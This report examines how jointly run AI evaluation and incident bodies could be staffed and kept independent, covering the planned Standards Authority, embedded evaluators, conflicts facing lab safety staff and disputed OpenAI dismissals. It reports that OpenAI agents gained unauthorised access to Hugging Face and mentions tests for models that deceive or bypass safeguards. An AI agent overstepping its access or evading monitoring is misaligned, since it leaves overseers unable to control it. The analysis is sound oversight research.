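# Staffing and independence in jointly run AI evaluation and incident bodies

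## What jointly run AI oversight bodies are and who could staff them

A jointly run AI oversight body is an organisation or panel that tests AI systems, or investigates incidents involving them, under the shared control of parties with separate interests. The parties may be rival companies, companies and outsiders, or several governments. They may share governance, funding, staffing or any combination of these. Most such bodies, existing or planned, deal with frontier AI, meaning the most capable current general-purpose models, which a small number of companies build.

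One argument for running such a body jointly is that the alternatives have weaknesses. A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. An outside tester invited by the company sees only what the company chooses to show. A government can in principle compel access, but it may not employ enough people who can use it. Joint control means no single party decides what to test or publish. But it also brings every party's interests into the organisation. This makes staffing harder than at an ordinary testing laboratory, because many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that make them.

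Ross Gruetzemacher, Alan Chan and colleagues made an early version of the proposal in 2023, in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*. They thought AI risk evaluation suffered from a narrow range of evaluators, poorly allocated effort and perverse incentives, and they proposed a consortium whose members would include AI developers and third-party evaluators. Much of the difficulty over staffing comes from putting developers and the people who check them in the same organisation.

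### Planned evaluation and incident investigation

A joint body can do two jobs, and they call for somewhat different people.

In a planned evaluation, the body sets its method in advance and applies it to every developer. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is the most prominent recent sketch of how this could work. Developers would hand over a model up to 30 days before release. Testers would then look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to bypass its safeguards. They would revise the tests perhaps every quarter, because models soon score too high on a fixed test for it to distinguish between them. At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would build its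 own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

Investigations respond to unplanned events. In *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts recounts how a large number of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. To explain such an event, investigators need the logs and the engineers who were on duty, and the company whose conduct is in question controls both.

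The difference between testing and investigating matters for staffing in at least two ways. A body can recruit testers months ahead and has time to check their ties, but it learns which company it will investigate only after something has gone wrong, and some of its staff may have worked there. A single biased investigator can also do more harm than a biased tester, because an investigation focuses on one company, while a test that every developer takes spreads the effect of the bias across all of them, at least roughly.

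### Forms that exist or are planned

The industry association is the lightest form of jointly run body. One example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on how to evaluate models and gives its members a way to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It does not pass or fail models, so the neutrality of its staff has mattered less than it would at a body that does.

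A self-regulatory organisation goes further by setting and enforcing rules for members of the industry that pays for it. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. No AI body of this kind is known to be operating, but three companies plan to create one, called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

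Several governments have set up public institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 these institutes began to work together as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that such institutes are well placed to shape common standards because they have technical staff, a mandate to deal with other countries, and the standing to bring a national industry together. The paper compares three possible memberships: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration, a statement on AI safety that ten countries and the European Union signed in May 2024; the United States and other signatories plus China; and a group open to all countries. A wider membership would have more legitimacy but would probably make it harder to agree on who may handle sensitive results.

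The last form is a channel between two governments. After a summit between President Trump and President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue on the technology. Such a channel needs only a few officials, who answer to their own governments and are not expected to be neutral. They are useful because they can speak for their governments quickly, which a neutral person could not do.

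### The plan for a Standards Authority

The Standards Authority grew out of Hassabis's July essay, which proposed a federally overseen body modeled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the funding because, he argued, the body would need large sums to hire first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if necessary.

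The essay proposes only that the board include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), which draws on an interview with Hassabis, describes a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award (the best-known prize in computer science), alongside people from industry, government and open-source projects. The difference matters greatly for control of the body, and a founding charter would have to specify whether independent members hold a majority.

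Hassabis's proposal quickly drew support. Fortune (2026) listed among its backers Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wanted stronger oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that his model was the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency, and that the body he wanted would have the power to block model releases from the day it began work. Hassabis and Amodei agreed that the federal government should oversee frontier AI but disagreed on whether it alone should have the final say.

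Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models with input from industry, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the proposal, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

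The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies planned to proceed with a standards body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They were already discussing the body before Amodei publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on an idea that originated in Hassabis's proposal, according to AFP's report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

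The Authority's planned functions are known only second-hand. According to Stan, who had not verified the plan independently, it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not set out its enforcement powers, though the working group has discussed candidates for chief executive. If that list of functions is right, the Authority would have a more modest role than the body Hassabis described. Writing standards for incident reports and certifying auditors is different work from investigating incidents and testing models, so such a body would need people who can draft and judge procedures, and relatively few who can spend a month attacking a new model. It could take on the larger role later, but its first hires might not suit that work.

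The lack of federal oversight would affect independence more than any of these details. FINRA's public governors outnumber its industry representatives, and the SEC oversees the whole board. An authority that the three leading developers set up for themselves could copy this board, but without an equivalent of the SEC, no outside body would be formally responsible for correcting members who came to favour the founders. Staffing and conflict-of-interest rules would have to protect independence without the help that a public regulator provides in finance.

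Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and said that the dispute was over who writes the rules and who gets to take part. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised President Trump against the proposed standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Both men have an interest in the outcome because they run companies that compete with the founders. But Gomez's question about participation is fair, and the published plans do not specify who can participate.

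The Authority does not appear to have launched as of early December 2026. One news aggregator has described it as launched, but no reliable report confirms this, and the companies' target date has not yet passed. The launch may be confused with a separate event on 4 December, when executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended a Buckingham Palace reception for the Dumfries House Principles, which are voluntary guidelines on accountability. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the guidelines are not meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis was the most notable technology figure behind them. He gave up running Google's AI efforts in August, remains chair of Google DeepMind, and says he will give more time to policy.

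### Evaluators and auditors inside single companies

Two other developments of September 2026 are arrangements of single companies, although they sound like joint oversight. In his essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei proposed three steps, which Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) summarises: outside evaluators with permanent access to check a developer's safety measures, common safety standards among the leading developers, and coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. These embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but sit inside the company, with access close to an employee's. The value of the pledge depends largely on the terms on which they work, such as who pays them and who can remove them.

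The other development is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September. The signatories promised internal controls during training and deployment, internal teams to verify that the monitoring works, third-party auditors to assess both, and an independent board committee to read the audit reports and enforce fixes. The Accord contains no formal enforcement mechanism. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to put minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

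In both cases one company lets in one set of outsiders, and no rival or government shares control. A joint body could still greatly affect both arrangements by setting the standards that auditors and embedded evaluators must meet. The Accord's signatories are due to hire auditors by 31 December, but the Authority that would certify auditors may not open until 2027. Each company may therefore choose its first auditor before the Authority can certify any, and auditors already in place will have an interest in what the standard requires.

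### Neutral and partisan

A neutral person has no material stake in the outcome and no duty or prior commitment to any side. A partisan is someone whom a side has chosen to press its interest, or who is inclined to do so without being asked. A neutral person can still hold opinions. For example, a tester who has concluded from past results that a company's safeguards are weak is neutral if the next result could change her view. A party appointee is a member whom one of the parties picks. Some party appointees judge fairly, so the way a person was appointed does not settle whether she is neutral.

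Partisanship for a company is the most familiar kind. An employee may go easy on her own employer. She may also be hard on a competitor, which is a danger in Elon Musk's suggestion that rival laboratories test one another's models before release. Established developers might also all be content with a test that they can pass and a newcomer cannot afford, and balancing their employees against one another would not prevent that. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had this worry in mind when Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. Fladgate quotes him as "deeply suspicious" of such requests.

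Staff may also favor their own country. An official on loan from a national institute may own no shares in any AI company and still want her country's developers to do well, or want to keep a dangerous finding from a foreign colleague. Hassabis would have a body set up by the United States test frontier models from any country. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American body funded by American industry as the arbiter of international standards. Putting more independent Americans on the board would not remove that objection.

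The third is commitment to a cause, which is harder to see because it need not involve money. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and within days Bilal Chughtai, a former Google DeepMind researcher, wrote that AI might kill everyone. People with such backgrounds know the systems and no longer work for the developers. But they have also taken a public position on how dangerous the systems are, and a developer could reasonably ask whether a reassuring test result would change their minds. The same concern applies to someone already committed to the view that the danger is imaginary. A disclosure form limited to shareholdings would reveal neither commitment. But a rule against strong opinions would exclude much of the field, including many people who formed their opinions by studying the evidence.

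### The candidates

Lab safety staff are employees of AI developers who test models, study their risks or oversee safeguards. They know things that outsiders mostly do not, such as how a model behaved during training, which safeguards the engineers distrust, where the logs are and what is missing from them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis, people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are the scarcest resource for any new body, and this expertise has increasingly gathered in private companies. But lab safety staff are not independent, because their salary, their duty of confidentiality and often their shares tie them to one of the parties. A body can hire them outright or borrow them as secondees, whom their employer lends for a fixed period with a right to return.

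Independent evaluators work for organisations outside the developers. One such organisation, METR, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who have tested models from several companies can tell ordinary failures from strange ones. However, companies grant them access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has some reason to be lenient about the current one, even if the company never asks for leniency. A joint body with guaranteed access could remove much of that incentive, which may be the best argument for moving independent evaluators into one.

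Civil servants bring public authority and, in a few countries, practical technical experience. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), for example, draws on three years of testing and research on frontier models. Government staff can also handle secrets, which matters because a body that sees every developer's unreleased models would attract spies and would sometimes produce findings of military value. But their authority can be more limited than it appears. The British institute says it does not seek to impose requirements on developers, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation. Civil servants lent to a joint body also bring their government's interests with them, though usually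 not those of any company.

Academics are strongest in measurement, the field's weakest area. There is no settled science of assessing frontier models yet, and evaluators often publish results without stating how uncertain they are. Statisticians and experimental scientists have spent careers on such problems. But most academics have never worked with an unreleased frontier model, few universities can pay for the computing, and some researchers depend on grants from the companies they would judge. Seniority is also a poor guide, because a Turing Award winner may lend a board authority but be no help in designing a test for deceptive agents.

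People from other safety fields, such as air accident investigators, nuclear inspectors and specialists in dangerous pathogens, are probably the most neutral about AI companies, since few of them have worked for one. Some also have expertise that tests need. For example, a biologist has to judge whether a model's answer would help somebody make a pathogen. The body Hassabis proposes would work with the US National Labs, the government's large research laboratories, on tests related to national security. Accident investigators know how to preserve evidence and question witnesses, but their experience can also mislead them, because an aircraft type changes little between inspections, while an AI system may change from week to week. They would need to work with someone who can read a model's logs, and for now that person is likely to come from a developer or one of the few independent evaluators.

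## What lab safety staff stand to gain and lose

Lab safety staff can have at least eight stakes in what an evaluation finds: shares, promotion, future jobs, loyalty to colleagues, duties of confidentiality, fear of dismissal, rivalry with other laboratories, and belief in the safety mission. Most of these give staff a reason to prefer findings that suit their employer. Some give them a reason to prefer the opposite, and a few can do either, depending on whose model is being tested. A joint body that hires or borrows lab staff needs to know which stakes each person has, because a remedy for one often leaves the others in place.

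### Shares and careers

AI developers pay their researchers partly in shares, which usually vest (become the employee's own) in stages over several years. A critical finding about their employer may lower the value of those shares, and one about a competitor may raise it. Anthropic recently sold shares to the public for the first time, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Staff at a listed company can see what their shares are worth every day, which probably makes the stake harder to forget. They can also sell their shares more easily, so a joint body could more reasonably ask recruits to do so.

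An employee who expects to hold her shares for years has some reason to want flaws found early, because an unreported flaw can lead to an expensive accident. After the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But such an employee would also prefer the company to fix flaws privately, so shares probably discourage staff from publishing problems more than from looking for them.

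In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an evaluator owns $3 million of her employer's shares, and a critical finding has a 10% chance of cutting their value by 20%. Her expected loss is 0.10 × 0.20 × $3 million, or $60,000. There is also a 5% chance that the company dismisses her over the finding, in which case she would lose another $2 million in unvested shares. This adds 0.05 × $2 million, or $100,000, for a total of $160,000.

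On these numbers, most of the loss comes from the risk of dismissal, so selling her vested shares would not remove it. The vested shares alone might even give her a reason to speak. If keeping quiet carried a 5% chance of an accident that halved the share price, silence would cost her an expected $75,000, more than the $60,000 she would lose on the shares by speaking. The threat to her job makes silence the better bet financially. One tester's finding may have much less than a 10% chance of moving the share price of a very large company, in which case dismissal matters even more by comparison.

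Promotion depends on managers who have products to release, so an employee who keeps holding up releases may be passed over to lead the next team. But safety researchers build careers on their findings, and a model that deceives its testers makes a better paper than one that behaves well. The hope of promotion can therefore push staff towards alarming results in research and reassuring ones in the week before a launch. What a company is willing to publish also affects which work earns credit. According to Capacity, the economist Tom Cunningham reportedly complained in an internal email that OpenAI was hesitant to publish studies that might show AI in a bad light. Safety staff also depend on the company to keep their teams going. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied having disbanded it, according to The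 Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

Few organisations can employ a frontier safety researcher, and people move between them often. In the open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 described their careers. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic. Jasmine Wang had interned at OpenAI and led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before she returned to the company. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Moves between competitors are also common. Jan Leike and John Schulman both left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In January 2026, key employees of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab went back to OpenAI. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*,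 treated their return as a sign of how fierce the competition for talent had become.

An evaluator may therefore be judging a past employer, a future one, or both. Evaluators who may want another job have a reason to be lenient towards any large developer that is hiring, including their current employer's competitors. This pressure is probably weaker for people in high demand. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who covers AI risk, argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies fear their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and attract talent. If he is right, well-known researchers can be blunt at less risk to their careers than junior ones.

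### Colleagues, secrets and rivals

Loyalty to colleagues softens findings about people. It probably has little effect on a routine test of a model, where no individual is to blame for the score. It matters much more in an investigation, where a finding that somebody ignored a warning may end a friend's career. Loyalty can also survive bad treatment. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak and colleagues wrote in a letter that the company had been "much more than a job" and expressed the utmost respect for their former colleagues. A former employee may thus remain attached to the people she would have to judge. She may also carry a grudge, which would make her findings harsher.

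Duties of confidentiality restrict what an employee can report, even if they don't affect her judgement. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give staff of METR, the outside evaluator, access close to an employee's. Anthropic's own employees were to share information with METR except in certain categories the company thought especially likely to leak, such as model architectures (the internal designs of models). *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in the Hindustan Times, describes the arrangement.

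The company's worry is reasonable, but a safety evaluation may need to examine the model's architecture. Evaluators currently learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. Some new designs might let a model reason for longer while writing less down. An employee who thinks such a design makes her company's model harder to monitor could tell the evaluator that she is worried, but perhaps not why. The evaluator would then lack inside knowledge where it would most improve the report.

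Rivalry can make employees hard on a competitor's model, but in a joint body they could also go easy on it because they know the competitor's staff will soon be testing theirs. If every company's staff did this, every model would pass. It is hard to say how strong rivalry is among safety researchers, who cooperate across companies more readily than their employers do. For example, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on preserving the chain of thought, with co-authors including Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Lawyers from different companies might give a joint body more trouble than the testers would.

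### Belief in the safety mission

Many people took up AI safety because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This belief pushes them to look hard for danger and to publish what they find, sometimes against their employer's wishes. It can also lead them to read an ambiguous result as a dangerous one. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some independent evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the largest risks to humanity.

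The same belief can also lead staff to protect their employer. Some safety staff join a leading developer because they expect somebody to build very powerful AI and would rather it were a careful company. If they think their employer is the careful one, a finding that makes it lose its lead looks to them like a loss for safety too. Such an employee would be lenient to her company for reasons she considers honourable, and giving up her shares would not change that. This may be the hardest of the eight stakes to deal with, because the body cannot remove it with money and may not be able to tell whether it favours the employer or works against it.

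### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees who fear being fired tend to say less, and to fewer people. The dispute over Korbak, Wang and Balesni is the most important recent case, though the two sides disagree about why it happened.

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni also worked on the incident. People inside OpenAI already disagreed about how much METR should see. According to Hindustan Times, Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Korbak warned that METR would not get enough access. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak messaged Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

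On 1 September The Information published a story about a technique in Astra, OpenAI's latest model, and within weeks OpenAI was looking for the source of the leak. Balesni says the company's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, which Greenblatt denies. They asked the three employees to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

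Two of the three connected their firing to their contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Balesni as writing that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings about losing the ability to monitor AI agents.

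Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. Korbak and colleagues write in the letter that she had been given access for recruiting work, had asked the IT department to remove it, and had opened a sensitive message by mistake, which she reported within minutes. All three say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

OpenAI rejects their explanation. In a statement of 9 October, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, its research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also cited a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the letter, and said the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. METR declined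 to comment.

Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. OpenAI has not published details of what it thinks the three did, so they cannot answer the accusation. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who is sympathetic to them, accepts that a company may have good legal and practical reasons for not explaining a dismissal (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). He also points to a precedent from April 2024, when OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks (Silicon, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*). Aschenbrenner says the company really objected to his taking security concerns to its board. That case is also disputed, so it gives some reason for suspicion but proves little about this one.

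The effect on other employees may not depend much on which side is right. If colleagues do not know what conduct led to the three dismissals, their safest course is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak says that former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with an interest in the dispute, and no survey of OpenAI's staff is available to check it. The three had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR, but this has not happened. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors, although *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the terms fall short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. The agreements also do not ensure that employees will talk freely to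 the assessors.

A joint body would face the same difficulty with secondees, since an employer that can dismiss a secondee when she returns can still influence her while she is away. Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives have asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, but a joint body would need firmer protection than a promise. Companies would have concerns too, because the body would hold several competitors' secrets. No developer would hand over an unreleased model if it thought a tester might disclose its design for the sake of safety. The two sides dispute whether anyone at OpenAI did this, but the body would need clear rules on such disclosures before it hired anyone.

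### Staff who want more caution than their employer

Safety staff clearly don't always side with their employers. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Wang counted 1,386 signatories in total and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all employees at frontier developers. The companies' leaders had not taken up the idea by then, and Altman and Dario Amodei endorsed pacing only in September.

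The letter shows that many employees will publicly ask for something their employer has not asked for. But it is weaker evidence of independence than it looks. If Wang's guess is right, about 90% of employees did not sign, and nobody knows how many of them disagreed and how many were cautious. A slowdown that applied to every company would also not obviously hurt the leading ones. And signing a letter about the whole industry is much less risky for an employee than blocking the release of their own company's model.

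Internal objections are better evidence, because they concern the employer's own conduct. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is indirect, since it comes from the House Democrats' letter to Altman, which relied on The New York Times (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If it is accurate, it also shows that divergence between staff and their employer can have limited effect, because the company carried on despite the warning.

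Staff who resign give up even more. When Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". By that August about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune. Daniel Kokotajlo left the same year because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly. He refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped its threat to take back departing employees' shares. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days after METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a turning point for him. Some staff leave for reasons other than catastrophic risk. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that an OpenAI researcher resigned early in 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT.

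These people acted against large financial interests, so not everyone follows the calculation in the example above. But if the strongest critics resign, the staff who remain will on average be more content with their employer, or less vocal about their concerns. A joint body would therefore get a skewed selection of views if it recruited only serving employees or only people who had resigned in protest.

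### Bias without calculation

The evaluator in the example weighs probabilities against dollars. Hardly anyone does this, and an evaluator can be biased without doing it. Don Moore, Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2006) made this argument about company auditors in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, after the American accounting scandals of the early 2000s. They thought that most auditors sincerely believed they were impartial, and that this belief was part of the problem. Their account differs from the natural explanation for the scandals, which was that corrupt auditors had knowingly traded their honesty for fees.

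The company under audit chose and paid its auditor, might buy consulting from the same firm, and might later offer the auditor a job. People in that position tend to accept welcome evidence quickly and search unwelcome evidence for flaws. Many accounting questions, such as what a doubtful asset is worth, have a range of defensible answers, which leaves plenty of room for this bias. It can then grow in small steps. An auditor who lets a minor irregularity pass one year will find it awkward to object to a slightly larger one the next, since she would have to admit her earlier mistake. Moore and colleagues called this process "moral seduction". Penalties do little to prevent it, because they deter only people who know they are doing wrong.

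Much of this account seems to apply to AI evaluators. Their standards are even less settled than those in accounting, their contact with the company is as close, and a lab employee depends on one company more than an auditor depends on one client. The account applies less well to outside evaluators who decline fees. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although it discloses in *Featured Research* that developers have given it access and computing credits. Such an evaluator still has a relationship to protect, but its income does not come from the company it judges. Moore and colleagues also based their theory on psychological research and the history of auditing, and did not measure how far auditors' opinions move.

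Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) measured such a shift among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 of these experts to assess the same four sex offenders' files. They randomly assigned each expert to the prosecution or the defence and led them to believe they were really working for that side. Each expert met briefly with a lawyer from the supposed side and then scored every offender on two standard scales. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised requires a good deal of judgement about matters such as remorse, while the Static-99R mostly counts facts such as age and earlier convictions.

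Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. On the psychopathy checklist, the gap was about 0.55 to 0.85 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) in three of the four files. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.85 means that a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score the offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if the experts were unbiased. On the more factual scale the gap was smaller, roughly 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations. Because the experts were assigned to sides at random, the gap cannot come from lawyers picking experts who already agreed with them. In real cases lawyers do pick their experts, which would presumably widen the gap.

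The experts had no stake in the outcome and had known their supposed employer for less than a day. Lab employees have much stronger ties, so it would be surprising if they were immune to the same effect. But the effect may not be the same size for them. A courtroom has two declared sides, and an expert may feel that helping one of them is part of the job, whereas a joint body can tell its staff that they serve the body. The experiment also compared the two groups of experts only with each other, so it does not show which group was further from the truth.

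The difference between the two scales is probably the most useful result for AI testing. A program that checks whether a model has solved a fixed set of problems leaves little room for allegiance to affect the score. Evaluators have more discretion when they choose the problems, decide how hard to try to bring out a dangerous ability, judge whether a model meant to deceive, and write the summary. Unlike the experts, who all received the same files, AI evaluators also decide when to stop gathering evidence, and one who hopes for a reassuring answer may stop a little early.

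Lab safety staff often disagree with the side that pays them, whereas Moore's auditors and Murrie's experts had no particular quarrel with theirs. How allegiance and alarm combine in one person is unknown. They might partly cancel out, but there is no reason to expect them to do so neatly. A tester could sincerely believe that AI companies are moving too fast, sign a letter saying so, and still judge her own team's safeguards too generously.

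## Choosing who runs the body

The head of a joint body with mixed loyalties can distort all of its assessments, often without editing any report, while an evaluator can distort only the ones she works on. The head is usually a chief executive who manages the staff, while a board and its chair set policy and can dismiss her. Some of the powers described below could belong to the chair instead, so a founding charter has to specify who holds each one.

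### What the head controls

The head has a large say in which models the body tests and which incidents get a full inquiry. These choices matter to developers. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that Hassabis told Axios being tested would signal that a laboratory matters, which he called "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". Other developers may prefer to stay out to avoid the delay. The Standards Authority would write its own criteria for which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round, according to 李's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

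The head also chooses who works on each case, so a biased head can affect verdicts more than a biased panellist can. Suppose that panels of three decide by majority whether an incident was serious, and that an ordinary panellist is equally likely to vote leniently or strictly. If one panellist votes leniently 65% of the time, the chance of a lenient verdict on her panel rises from 50% to about 58%. If the head has the same bias when choosing panellists, so that each of the three is 65% likely to vote leniently, the chance rises to about 72% on every panel. These figures are invented and assume that panellists vote independently, but any similar numbers would also show the head's bias having the larger effect.

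Bias in choosing cases is harder still to correct, because nobody votes on an incident that the head declines to investigate. Outsiders may not notice the bias either, since there is no report to criticise.

Someone also has to settle disputes, such as when two evaluators disagree about whether a model meant to deceive them, or a company claims that a paragraph would reveal a trade secret. If the head decides these questions alone, a small preference can push many reports in the same direction. The head can also influence when reports appear, and can easily defend a delay because there is always another check to run. A warning may change what a company does if it is published a week before a model's release, but probably won't if it is published a week after.

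The head of a new body can set its priorities within weeks. On 4 October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, a US government task force, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations on AI. By 17 October, Clayton had named incident reporting as a central priority, and the task force was considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. The task force belongs to one government, but the head of a joint body could set its agenda just as early.

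### The search for a chief executive

The companies behind the Standards Authority were already considering candidates to run it in September 2026. The Information first reported this, and Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives the fullest list of names from that report. For chief executive, the working group had considered Sriram Krishnan, a former venture capitalist who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor, were on a shortlist for chair.

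The group was also considering two people as scientific advisers. Beth Barnes founded and runs METR. Paul Christiano advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre, and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

Accounts differ on how far the search had gone. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) says the companies had approached both Krishnan and Prabhakar. Asianet Newsable says only that the group had considered them, and 李 adds that some people on the list had not been formally approached and that some might no longer be in contention. No appointment was public by 4 December.

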